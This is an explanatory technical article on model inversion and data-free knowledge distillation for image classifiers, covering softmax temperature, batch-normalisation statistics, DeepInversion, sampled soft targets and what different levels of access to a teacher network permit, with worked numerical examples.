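# Model inversion: recovering training-like data from a trained network and using it for data-free distillation

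## What it means to invert a trained network

Model inversion searches for inputs that a trained neural network responds to as it did to its training data. The search uses the network's weights and usually starts from random noise. The resulting inputs can be used for data-free distillation, in which a second network, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of the first, the teacher, without any of the teacher's original training data. Most of this work has dealt with networks that classify images.

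Inversion is needed when someone has a trained classifier, wants a different one to do the same job, and has only the network to work with. *Dreaming to Distill* (Yin, Molchanov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone who has ResNet-152, a very deep image classifier, and wants the faster ResNet-18 to do its job. The standard method runs the original training images through both networks. But the training set may hold millions or even billions of images, which are awkward to store and move, and its owner may be willing to share the model but not the data, for reasons of privacy, security or competition. *Data-Free Knowledge Distillation for Deep Neural Networks* (Lopes, Fenu and Starner, 2017) adds that a published dataset is usually a small part of the internal one used to train the best models.

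### What a classifier computes

An image enters a classifier as a long list of numbers, the intensities of its pixels, and passes through a stack of layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds offsets called biases, and applies a simple non-linear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. The types and sizes of the layers and the connections between them make up the architecture; training supplies the weights. The last layer produces one score per class. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

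$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$, and $\tau$ is a number called the temperature, which equals 1 in ordinary use.

Training also needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong an output is. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class $y$. The loss is close to zero when $p_y$ is near one and grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats over many small batches of examples.

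Inversion holds the weights fixed and moves the pixels instead. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradient with respect to the weights, also yields the gradient with respect to the input. A classifier with a single layer shows how closely the two are related. If a logit is the product $z = w \cdot x$ of weights $w$ and an image $x$, then its gradient with respect to $w$ is $x$, and its gradient with respect to $x$ is $w$. A training step therefore adds a multiple of the image to the weights, and an inversion step adds a multiple of the weights to the image. Deep networks put many layers in between, but the general problem keeps a simple form:

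$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x} \; \ell(f(x), y) + R(x)$$

The function $f$ is the network with its weights fixed, $\ell$ is the loss, and $y$ is the target class. The penalty $R$ expresses a prior, which is an assumption, not taken from the teacher, about what inputs look like. A common prior is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Computing the gradient exactly requires white-box access, meaning access to the architecture and weights. Someone with black-box access, who sees only the outputs for chosen inputs, has to estimate the gradient.

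### Distillation and soft outputs

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its usual form, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators. Yin and colleagues write the simplest version as

$$\min_{W_S} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(x), p_S(x)\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

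where $W_S$ stands for the student's weights, and $p_T(x)$ and $p_S(x)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give for input $x$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. No correct labels appear in the formula. It does require a set of inputs, $\mathcal{X}$, and data-free distillation fills that set with synthetic images, the images that inversion produces.

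The teacher's probabilities carry more than a label does. Hinton and colleagues remark that a classifier is unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but far more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. Suppose a teacher has just these three classes, car, garbage truck and carrot, and receives two photographs, both of cars. For a low sports car its logits are 8, 3 and −2; for a boxy van they are 8, 5 and −2. (The numbers are invented.)

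| Image | Label | Probabilities at temperature 1 | Probabilities at temperature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports car | car | 0.993, 0.007, 0.00005 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| Boxy van | car | 0.953, 0.047, 0.00004 | 0.59, 0.33, 0.08 |

If images of a van and a sports car share a label, a student trained on labels alone gets the same target for both. From the teacher's outputs, it can also learn that both vehicles are more like trucks than carrots, and that the van is more like a truck than the sports car is. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) explains this geometrically, saying that high probabilities for several classes suggest that an image lies near the boundary between them.

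At temperature 1, much of this information sits in probabilities so small that they hardly affect the loss. Raising the temperature increases these probabilities. Both networks use the same high temperature while the student trains, and afterwards the student goes back to 1. Hinton and colleagues show that at very high temperatures, with each image's logits centred on zero, the method amounts to minimising the squared difference between the two networks' logits. But when they shrank the student to 30 units in each of its two hidden layers, lower temperatures, between 2.5 and 4, worked best, perhaps because such a small network does better when it ignores the most negative logits.

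Their tests on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, indicate how much the soft outputs transfer. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained on labels made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the large one's outputs at temperature 20, it made 74.

Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still classified most of the test 3s correctly, missing 133 of 1,010, mostly because its bias for that class was much too low. After they corrected the bias, it missed 14, a success rate of 98.6%. That rate is slightly inflated because they chose the correction that gave the best result on the test set. Even so, the student had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's outputs on other digits. This is encouraging for anyone whose substitute images cover the original data imperfectly, although the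 remaining digits here were all real handwriting. When the student trained on only 7s and 8s, it got 47.3% of the test set wrong, or 13.2% after a similar correction.

### Normalisation layers

Many networks contain layers that rescale the numbers passing through them, which makes training faster and more stable. In batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced, the layer takes one channel (the output of one filter, in an image network) and computes its mean $\mu_B$ and variance $\sigma_B^2$ over the current batch of training images. It then replaces each value $x$ with

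$$y = \gamma \, \frac{x - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

where training sets the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training, then, the output for one image depends on the other images in its batch. Nobody wants that once the network is in use, so the finished network substitutes a fixed mean and variance for each channel, in practice running averages gathered during training. Anyone who downloads the network gets these averages along with the weights. They are a summary of how the training data looked from inside the network, layer by layer, though they describe no single image.

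Layer normalisation, from Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, uses nearly the same formula but takes its averages in another direction. For a layer with $H$ units whose values for one input are $a_1, \dots, a_H$, it computes

$$\mu = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{i=1}^{H} a_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{i=1}^{H} (a_i - \mu)^2$$

Layer normalization computes a separate mean and variance for each input, in the same way during training and use. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives the same definition and notes that the method suits sequences of varying length, for which batch statistics may be unreliable. The layer keeps its learned scale and shift but no running averages, so it has no stored summary of the training data for someone inverting the network to use.

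### Three aims that share a name

Researchers use "inversion" for at least three tasks. One is to find inputs typical of a class. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) did this by following the gradient of a class score with respect to the image until the score was very high. The resulting image need not match any training photograph.

Another goal of inversion, studied in security research, is to recover the exact training examples or private facts about the people in them. Whether class-typical images ever amount to such a recovery is a separate question. Recovery also differs from membership inference, which *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) covers. There the attacker already has a record and tries to determine whether it was in the training set.

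The word can also mean finding the one input behind a given internal representation. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, ran an image through a network, kept the numbers that some layer produced, and searched for an image that would produce the same numbers:

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x} \; \|\Phi(x) - \Phi_0\|^2 + \lambda R(x)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the network up to the chosen layer, $\Phi_0$ is the target representation, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the prior. Inverting the early layers recovered something close to the original photograph. Inverting the deepest layers produced several different images with nearly the same representation, including, for one flamingo, images with copies of the bird at various places and sizes. When Mahendran and Vedaldi weakened the prior considerably, the representations still matched very well, but the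 images hardly resembled anything natural. A close match inside the network therefore does not guarantee a realistic image. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a second network to do the reconstruction and recovered colours and rough contours even from the class probabilities alone.

Distillation needs inputs typical of a class. Someone without the training data has no stored representation of a particular image from which to reconstruct it. Exact copies of the training examples would work but are not necessary, because the distillation formula requires only a large set of inputs on which the teacher's outputs are informative.

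### From early network inversion to 2017

Mahendran and Vedaldi trace the inversion of neural networks by backpropagation to work by R. J. Williams in 1986 and by Linden and Kindermann in 1989. Neither work used priors about natural images.

The term "model inversion" came from security research and did not originally involve images or gradients. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, studied a linear model that predicts a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from age, height, genetic markers and other facts. Their attacker knows the patient's dose and some background information, and wants to infer a genetic marker. The attacker scores each possible value of the marker by how well the model's prediction fits the known dose and how common the value is, then picks the most likely one. This beat guessing from population frequencies by up to 22 percentage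 points.

A face image of some 10,000 pixels has too many possible values to try them all, so Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, used gradient descent on the input to raise a face classifier's confidence in one person's name. The classifiers were small, trained on 40 people with seven photographs of each. Workers recruited online used the reconstructed image to try to pick the person out of a line-up, and they were right in 75% of cases overall for the simplest classifier, which had no hidden layers. Deeper networks gave blurrier faces. The line-up used photographs of the target that were not in the training data, so the test measured whether the image resembled the person rather than whether it copied a training photograph. Because each class was one person, an image typical of the class also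 breached that person's privacy, which it need not do for a class such as "banana".

In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) generated images of a class, such as bananas, by starting from noise and adjusting the image towards that class. This worked poorly until they added a prior that neighbouring pixels should be correlated. They wanted to see what the network had learned, and one result shows why that is useful. The images for "dumbbell" included a muscular arm, perhaps because the training photographs rarely showed a dumbbell without one. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) recounts how the company released the code as DeepDream and a small art movement grew up around it.

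Lopes and colleagues used inversion for distillation in 2017. *Knowledge Distillation and Student-Teacher Learning for Visual Intelligence* (2020), a review of the field, credits them as the first to reconstruct a training set from the teacher and recorded statistics. While the data are still available, the teacher's owner runs them through the network and records statistics of its layers' activations. Later, someone without the data draws target activations from those statistics and adjusts an input, starting from noise, until the teacher's activations match the target. They then train the student on the resulting images. The search follows Mahendran and Vedaldi's method, except that the target is drawn from statistics instead of being one image's representation.

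How well this works depends heavily on the record. Means and covariances from the last layer alone don't narrow down the input enough, since many different inputs produce the same final scores. Adding statistics from the other layers helps. Lopes and colleagues also tried "spectral" records, which compress the activations of the whole network, or of each pair of layers, instead of averaging them. On MNIST, with students about half the size of their teachers, the test accuracies were as follows.

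| What trained the student | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Images from last-layer statistics | 68.75% | 77.30% |
| Images from all-layer statistics | 76.38% | 85.61% |
| Images from whole-network spectral records | 89.41% | 90.28% |
| Images from layer-pair spectral records | 91.24% | 92.47% |
| Real images, ordinary distillation | 95.74% | 98.91% |

A gap of several points remains even on handwritten digits, which are an easy case. The results of a larger test, on one yes-or-no attribute of celebrity faces, are harder to interpret. Synthetic images made from last-layer statistics gave 54.12% accuracy, little better than chance, and those made from whole-network spectral records gave 77.56%. Ordinary distillation with the real photographs gave only 69.53%, although the same small network reached 81.59% when trained directly on the labels. The distillation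 baseline was probably weak, so the synthetic images' higher score is little evidence that they work better than real ones.

*Data-Free Adversarial Distillation* (2019) objects that a method which needs stored metadata is not completely data-free. The objection is fair, because someone has to record the metadata while the data are still available. Lopes and colleagues even drew their starting noise from the pixel mean and variance of the training set. Most trained networks come without such records. But networks with batch normalisation already contain a mean and a variance for every normalised channel, which Yin and colleagues later used in their method, DeepInversion.

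## What must be known about the teacher before starting

White-box inversion needs both the teacher's weights and its architecture, and someone can have the weights without the architecture. A trained network usually comes as a file of numbers, separate from the code that applies them to an image. In PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, the file normally holds a "state dictionary", which maps each layer's name to its weights and includes the running means of batch normalisation layers. In *Model persistence and checkpoints*, Fleuret recommends this arrangement because a file that stores the whole model depends on the code that built it and may break when that code changes.

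### Why the weights are not enough

The architecture determines the path along which a gradient travels from the output back to the pixels. Suppose a network has $L$ layers, and layer $l$ has weights $W_l$, biases $b_l$ and a non-linear function $\phi$:

$$a_l = W_l h_{l-1} + b_l, \qquad h_l = \phi(a_l)$$

The image is $h_0 = x$, and the last layer skips $\phi$ and outputs the logits, $z = a_L$. Write $g_l$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to $a_l$. The chain rule starts at the logits and works backwards:

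$$g_L = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}, \qquad g_l = \phi'(a_l) \odot \left(W_{l+1}^{\top} g_{l+1}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x} = W_1^{\top} g_1$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. With the cross-entropy loss at temperature 1, $g_L$ is simply $p - y$, the teacher's probabilities minus the target probabilities. For three layers the whole product is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x} = W_1^{\top} D_1 W_2^{\top} D_2 W_3^{\top} (p - y)$$

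where $D_l$ is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes $\phi'(a_l)$. If $\phi$ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero, each slope is 1 where the value was positive and 0 where it was negative. The slopes therefore depend on the image, and computing them requires running the network forwards correctly first. Anyone who puts the layers in the wrong order, or picks the wrong $\phi$, gets a different product.

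Without the architecture, it is also unclear what the stored numbers mean. A batch normalisation layer with 64 channels stores a scale, a shift, a mean and a variance, each as a list of 64 numbers that can be identified only by its name or position. ReLUs and pooling layers are missing from the file because a state dictionary has entries only for layers with learned parameters or stored buffers. A convolution's stride, the number of pixels the filter moves at each step, can't be determined from the shape of its weights.

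Finally, the architecture shows which layer the stored training-data statistics describe. A stored mean describes the inputs to one normalisation layer, so a method that uses it has to measure the synthetic images' mean activations at the same point. If the layer comes before a ReLU, for example, some of its stored means may be negative. Means measured after the ReLU could never match those, because a ReLU's outputs are never negative.

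### The same weights in two networks

A very small case shows how much can go wrong even when every weight is in its proper layer. Take an "image" of two pixels, $x = (1, 1)$, and these weights, with no biases:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w_2 = (-4,\; 1)$$

Network A is a plain two-layer network, $z = w_2 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x)$. Network B adds a shortcut that carries the input past the first layer, $z = w_2 \cdot (x + \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x))$. Shortcuts like this distinguish ResNets from plain networks. This one has no weights, so if both networks had the same $W_1$ and $w_2$, their weight files would be identical.

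| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| First layer before the ReLU | (−1, 4) | (−1, 4) |
| Values passed to the second layer | (0, 4) | (1, 5) |
| Output | 4 | 1 |
| Gradient of the output with respect to the pixels | (3, 1) | (−1, 2) |

Suppose the teacher is network B, but the person inverting it assumes network A and tries to raise the output. A step of 0.1 times A's gradient moves the image to (1.3, 1.1). This would raise network A's output from 4 to 5, but it lowers the teacher's output from 1 to 0.9. The weights can't be inverted without the architecture, though their names and shapes often allow a good guess at it.

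### What to establish first

It is worth writing down the teacher's layer types, normalisation, input size, pixel scaling, and class names in order, and whether an earlier checkpoint exists.

The teacher's type of normalisation determines which methods can be used. Vision transformers and ConvNeXt, two modern families of image classifier, use layer normalisation, so they lack the stored statistics on which most data-free distillation relies (He, Chu and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Statistical Priors*). Layer types matter even for methods designed to work on any architecture. He and colleagues' method, for example, needs a map of which parts of an image support each class. In ConvNeXt this map comes from the last feature map before pooling, but in a vision transformer it has to be assembled from attention-weighted patches.

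The teacher's input size is easy to get wrong because networks with the same name can take different sizes. The standard AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, takes images 227 pixels square, but Nayak, Mopuri and colleagues (2019), in *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation in Deep Networks*, modified it to take images 32 pixels square. They also enlarged MNIST's digits from 28 to 32 pixels. Some networks average over all positions before the last layer, so they accept an image of the wrong size without an error, even though the objects in it are at a scale absent from the training data.

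Mistakes in pixel scaling are easier to miss. Many training programs subtract a mean from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation. If those are 0.5 and 0.25, black (0) becomes −2 and white (1) becomes 2. A search that keeps the teacher's inputs between 0 and 1 would then cover only mid-grey to light grey. The constants are usually in the data-loading code, not the weights file. They are also statistics of the training data, so *ZOPGA-KD* (Mukherjee, Pulikunnel and colleagues, 2026) avoids using them. It creates images with values between 0 and 1, although its teachers were trained on normalised inputs, and later normalises the images with the mean and standard deviation of the synthetic set.

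Computing the gradient requires only class numbers, but class names help in judging the images, and some methods use them as a source of information. In a method by He and colleagues, a language model describes each class in several ways, a text encoder turns the descriptions into vectors, and the generator, the network that makes the synthetic images, takes those vectors as input. This is impossible if the classes are numbered but not named. If a few ordinary photographs of the named classes are available, running them through the rebuilt teacher is an easy way to check the architecture, pixel scaling and class order together.

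An earlier checkpoint, a copy of the network saved before some of its training, can reveal what that training added. For a classifier with a single layer, one plain training step on one image changes the weights for each class by a multiple of that image, so subtracting the two checkpoints recovers the image up to scale. In a deeper network, dividing the difference by the step size gives the gradient for that step. The survey *Data-Free Knowledge Transfer* (2021) describes GradInversion, which turns noise into images by matching such gradients. After thousands of steps, the difference mixes the effects of many images and is far harder to interpret.

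### What the final layer reveals

Nayak and colleagues showed in 2019 that the weights of the last layer alone say something useful about the training data. That layer holds one weight vector $w_k$ for each class, and it computes the class's logit by multiplying $w_k$ with the values from the layer before. The logit is high when those values point in the same direction as $w_k$, which makes the vector a kind of template for the class. If two templates point in similar directions, the teacher treats the two classes as similar. Nayak and colleagues measure this by the cosine of the angle between them:

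$$C(i, j) = \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\|w_i\| \, \|w_j\|}$$

They then rescale each row of $C$ so that its smallest entry is 0 and its largest is 1. Here is the calculation for the car, garbage truck and carrot from the earlier example, with invented templates of two numbers each.

| Class | Template | Cosine with car, truck, carrot | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | (2, 0) | 1, 0.6, −0.6 | 1, 0.75, 0 |
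| Garbage truck | (3, 4) | 0.6, 1, 0.28 | 0.44, 1, 0 |
| Carrot | (−3, 4) | −0.6, 0.28, 1 | 0, 0.55, 1 |

The rescaling loses some information because it sets the least similar class to 0, however similar that class is. In the truck's row, the carrot's cosine of 0.28 becomes 0.

Each row then sets the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. Each sample from this distribution is a list of positive numbers that add up to 1, which makes it a possible output for the teacher. The parameters must be positive, so the zeros in the table have to be replaced with a small value, say 0.05. For the car, the parameters become (1, 0.75, 0.05). Dividing them by their sum gives the average output, about (0.56, 0.42, 0.03).

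Before sampling, Nayak and colleagues multiply the parameters by a scaling factor $\beta$, which controls the spread but leaves the average unchanged. In this example, the standard deviation of the car's probability is 0.30 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.46 with $\beta = 0.1$. With the smaller value, most samples put nearly all the probability on one class. Nayak and colleagues made half their images with each value. A sample drawn from the car's distribution may well favour the truck, but this does no harm because the image's target is the sample itself, not the label "car".

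Suppose the sampled target is $y = (0.62, 0.36, 0.02)$ for car, truck and carrot. The search starts from a noise image and changes its pixels to reduce the cross-entropy $-\sum_k y_k \log p_k$ between the target and the teacher's output $p$. If the teacher at first gives each class one third, the loss is 1.10. Its minimum is 0.74, reached when the output equals the target. At temperature 1 the gradient at the logits is $p - y$, which starts at (−0.29, −0.03, 0.31), so the first step should raise the car's logit, raise the truck's very slightly and lower the carrot's. The chain rule converts this gradient into one for the pixels. The process repeats for every sampled target, and the finished images are used to train the student.

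Computing the class similarities requires only the last layer's weights, which someone without the architecture could still find in a weights file if the layer's name or shape identifies it. But generating the images requires gradients through the entire teacher.

On MNIST, the student reached 98.77% accuracy when trained on 24,000 synthetic images, compared with 99.25% when distilled on the real ones. The gap was much wider on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The AlexNet teacher scored 83.03%. A student half its size scored 80.08% when distilled on real photographs and 69.56% when trained on 40,000 synthetic images. (Mukherjee and colleagues list the 69.56% beside an AlexNet teacher at 84.95%, but they trained that teacher themselves.) On all three datasets Nayak and colleagues tried, the sampled targets worked much better than targets that put all the probability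 on a single class, which supports the idea that class similarities help.

The CIFAR-10 figure is now mainly of historical interest. Micaelli and Storkey (2019) reported results 17 points higher that same year in *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, although they attribute part of the gain to more efficient architectures. Nayak and colleagues' AlexNet also contained batch normalisation layers, but their method did not use the statistics stored in them.

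### What each level of access permits

Many teachers are available only through an online service that takes an image and returns an answer. Anyone using such a service needs to know the input size and accepted pixel range, but not the teacher's architecture. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) argue in *Data-Free Model Extraction* that the student can be any sufficiently large network of a kind that suits the task.

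If the service returns logits, a zeroth-order estimate can replace the exact gradient, but this takes many extra queries. Mukherjee and colleagues use such estimates to adjust images directly, and Truong and colleagues use them to train a generator. Probabilities work almost as well, because at temperature 1 their logarithms differ from the logits only by a constant shared by all classes.

Some services return only the name of the most likely class. A tiny change to the image then usually doesn't change the answer, so estimating the teacher's gradients from such changes fails. Zhang, Chen and Lyu (2022), in *IDEAL*, and Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, instead compute gradients through the student, whose weights they have, and use the teacher only for labels. Sanyal and colleagues note that this also works against defences that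 distort the probabilities but leave the top class unchanged.

| Access to the teacher | What it permits | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and all weights | Exact gradients to the pixels or to a generator; use of final-layer weights and any stored statistics | Yin and colleagues; Nayak and colleagues; Micaelli and Storkey |
| Logits or probabilities only | Zeroth-order estimates of the gradient; distillation on soft outputs | Truong and colleagues; Mukherjee and colleagues |
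| Top label only | Image synthesis with the student's gradients; training on the teacher's labels | Zhang and colleagues; Sanyal and colleagues |

### When "black-box" does not mean black-box

Papers use "black-box" inconsistently, so the label doesn't reliably show what access a method needs. It is more useful to check whether the method passes gradients through the teacher. For example, Mukherjee and colleagues list three generator methods from 2019 among those that work in a black-box setting, but two of them require gradients through the teacher: Micaelli and Storkey's method and the one in *Data-Free Learning of Student Networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019).

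Chen and colleagues' method requires gradients through the teacher. This is easy to miss because they write that the teacher's architecture may be unknown "except some interfaces", and their student learns from the teacher's outputs alone. But they train the generator by backpropagation through the teacher, and one term of its loss uses the features just before the teacher's final layer. Dropping that term lowered the student's accuracy on MNIST only from 98.20% to 97.25%, so access to the features is not essential. The gradients are still needed without it, because the remaining terms also depend on the teacher's output for each generated image. Mukherjee and colleagues classify the method as "white-box" later in their paper.

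Micaelli and Storkey train a generator to find images on which teacher and student disagree. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the generator's loss and $W_G$ its weights, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_G} = \left( \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial p_T} \frac{\partial p_T}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial p_S} \frac{\partial p_S}{\partial x} \right) \frac{\partial x}{\partial W_G}$$

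The factor $\partial p_T / \partial x$ is the product of the teacher's layer-by-layer derivatives, and nobody can compute it exactly from outputs alone. The student's update has no such factor, because the teacher's output does not depend on the student's weights. Truong and colleagues draw this distinction. They also train a generator to seek disagreement, but must estimate its gradient because they cannot backpropagate through the teacher.

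Zhang and colleagues also classify both methods as white-box distillation. *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity* (2024) says the major difference between data-free distillation and data-free model stealing, the security field's name for copying a black-box model, is that distillation needs the teacher's gradients. Methods are sometimes mislabelled in the security field too. *Data-Free Knowledge Transfer* lists among its model attacks a method that relies on batch normalisation statistics, and notes that these are not available in a black-box setting.

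## Optimising images against the teacher's stored statistics

With white-box access to the teacher, the most direct way to make synthetic images is to adjust their pixels by gradient descent. The basic procedure has six steps.

1. Fill a batch of images with random noise. Yin and colleagues draw every pixel value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Choose a target class for each image.
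3. Run the batch through the teacher, with its weights fixed, and compute the cross-entropy between its outputs and the target classes.
4. Backpropagate to find the gradient of this loss with respect to every pixel.
5. Move each pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a set number of times, then save the images.

The teacher should run in inference mode, so that its batch normalisation layers use their stored averages rather than averages computed from the noise.

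### Why the class loss is not enough

This search soon finds images that the teacher assigns to the right class with near certainty, but people can't recognise anything in them. In *MixMix*, Li, Zhu and colleagues optimised four images with the class loss and a smoothness prior. The loss quickly fell to zero, but the images had almost no visible features of their classes.

A classifier discards most of the information in its input. An ImageNet classifier typically turns 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 pixels in three colours) into 1,000 scores, so a vast number of images must share the same scores. Li and colleagues give the example of a layer that averages four neighbouring values. If its output is 1, the inputs may have been 1, 1, 1, 1 or 4, 0, 0, 0 or −10, 12, 1, 1. Almost every convolutional network averages a 7 × 7 grid of values just before its last layer. ReLUs also lose information, since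 an output of zero could have come from any negative input.

Another reason is that tiny changes to many pixels add up. Suppose a classifier has a single linear layer, and each weight for the class "banana" is either 0.01 or −0.01. Shifting each of the image's 150,528 numbers by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the banana logit by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. If all 1,000 logits were equal before and the others don't change, the probability of "banana" goes from 0.1% to over 99.9%. But a shift of 0.01 is too small to notice on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Gradient descent can exploit the same effect in deep networks, even though they are not linear.

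The search also slows once the teacher is confident. The gradient at the logits is $p - y$, so when the target class reaches a probability of 0.99, its entry is only −0.01. An image that began as noise and needed only slight changes to reach that confidence still looks like noise.

### Penalties on the pixels

The usual first remedy is a prior that rules out images no camera would produce. Mordvintsev and colleagues needed one to get their bananas. In the version that Yin and colleagues call DeepDream, the prior consists of two penalties:

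$$R_{\text{prior}}(\hat{x}) = \alpha_{\text{tv}} \sum_{s} \|\hat{x} - \text{shift}_s(\hat{x})\|_2 + \alpha_{\ell_2} \|\hat{x}\|_2$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the synthetic image, the $\alpha$s are weights chosen by hand, and $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares. The first term, total variation, prevents speckle by comparing the image with copies of itself shifted by one pixel horizontally, vertically and along both diagonals. For example, a row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 changes by 1 at each of its three steps, so its penalty is √3, or about 1.73. The row 0, 0, 1, 1 has one sharp edge and a penalty of 1, and the even ramp 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 has a penalty of about 0.58. Because the penalty is lower for ramps than for edges, giving it too much weight blurs the image.

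The second term penalises the overall size of the pixel values. Without it, the search could raise a logit by making a few pixels extremely bright or dark. If the teacher's inputs have had the dataset's mean subtracted, zero is the average colour, so the term pulls pixels towards it. The penalty probably mattered little in practice, since Yin and colleagues gave it a weight of only 3 × 10⁻⁸ on CIFAR-10 and dropped it in some ImageNet runs.

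Two further precautions act on the pixels without adding a term to the loss. On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues randomly flip the image and shift it by up to 30 pixels before each pass through the teacher. This favours shapes that the teacher recognises anywhere over patterns that work only at one exact position. They also clip the pixels to the range possible for real images after scaling, from $-m/s$ to $(1-m)/s$ for a channel with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. For red in ImageNet, with $m = 0.485$ and $s = 0.229$, the range is −2.12 to 2.25.

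All this makes the images smoother but not much more like the training data. Yin and colleagues made DeepDream images with a ResNet-50, which classified all of them correctly, and then tested other ImageNet classifiers on them. The search had mostly found patterns peculiar to the ResNet-50, because ResNet-18, a close relative, classified only 28.0% of the images correctly, and VGG-11, an older design without shortcut connections, only 6.7%.

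### Matching the stored mean and variance

DeepInversion adds a penalty on what happens inside the teacher. It measures each channel's mean and variance on the batch of synthetic images and penalises any difference from the values stored in the batch normalisation layers. For a layer with activations $a$, a batch of $B$ images and a grid of $H \times W$ positions, the values for channel $c$ are

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{BHW} \sum_{b,h,w} a_{b,c,h,w}, \qquad \sigma_c^2 = \frac{1}{BHW} \sum_{b,h,w} (a_{b,c,h,w} - \mu_c)^2$$

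The averages run over all the images and all the positions. In a layer with an 8 × 8 grid, a batch of 256 images supplies 16,384 activations per channel. Collecting the channels of layer $l$ into lists $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l^2$, and writing $\bar{\mu}_l$ and $\bar{\sigma}_l^2$ for the stored values, the penalty is

$$R_{\text{feature}}(\hat{x}) = \sum_l \|\mu_l(\hat{x}) - \bar{\mu}_l\|_2 + \sum_l \|\sigma_l^2(\hat{x}) - \bar{\sigma}_l^2\|_2$$

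The mean term prevents images in which some feature, such as a certain edge or texture, is stronger or weaker on average than in the training data. The variance term prevents images in which a feature has the right average but is spread wrongly, for instance present at the same moderate strength everywhere when real photographs have it strongly in a few places and hardly at all elsewhere. The whole search then minimises

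$$\ell(f(\hat{x}), y) + R_{\text{prior}}(\hat{x}) + \alpha_{\text{f}} R_{\text{feature}}(\hat{x})$$

Nothing else in the six steps changes.

For example, suppose a single channel has the activations 0, 1, 2 and 5. Their mean is 2 and their variance is (4 + 1 + 0 + 9)/4 = 3.5. If the layer's stored mean is 1 and its stored variance is 2, the penalty is |2 − 1| + |3.5 − 2| = 1 + 1.5 = 2.5.

Raising one activation $a_i$ by a small amount raises the mean by a quarter of that amount and changes the variance by $2(a_i - \mu)/4$ times that amount. Both the mean and the variance are too high here, so both effects have positive coefficients in the gradient.

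| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Gradient of the mean term | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient of the variance term | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| Activation after a step of 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 4.3 |

The new mean is 1.9 and the new variance is 2.24, so the penalty falls to 0.9 + 0.24 = 1.14. The first activation went up even though the mean was too high, because it was so far below the others that raising it reduced the variance. In a real search the step applies to the pixels, so the chain rule carries these gradients back through the earlier layers, where they combine with those from thousands of other channels.

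Further steps could bring the penalty to zero, but more than one set of images would do this. The activations −1, 1, 1, 3 have a mean of 1 and a variance of 2 in any order, so the penalty does not determine which image in the batch, or which part of an image, should have the strong activation. Kim, Park and colleagues (2022), in *NaturalInversion*, object to optimising pixels against stored statistics mainly because these are averages and contain nothing specific to an individual image. The statistics are also far fewer than the pixel values to be chosen. A ResNet-34 has 36 batch normalisation layers with 8,512 channels in total, so it stores 17,024 means and variances, while a batch of 256 CIFAR-10 images has 786,432 pixel values.

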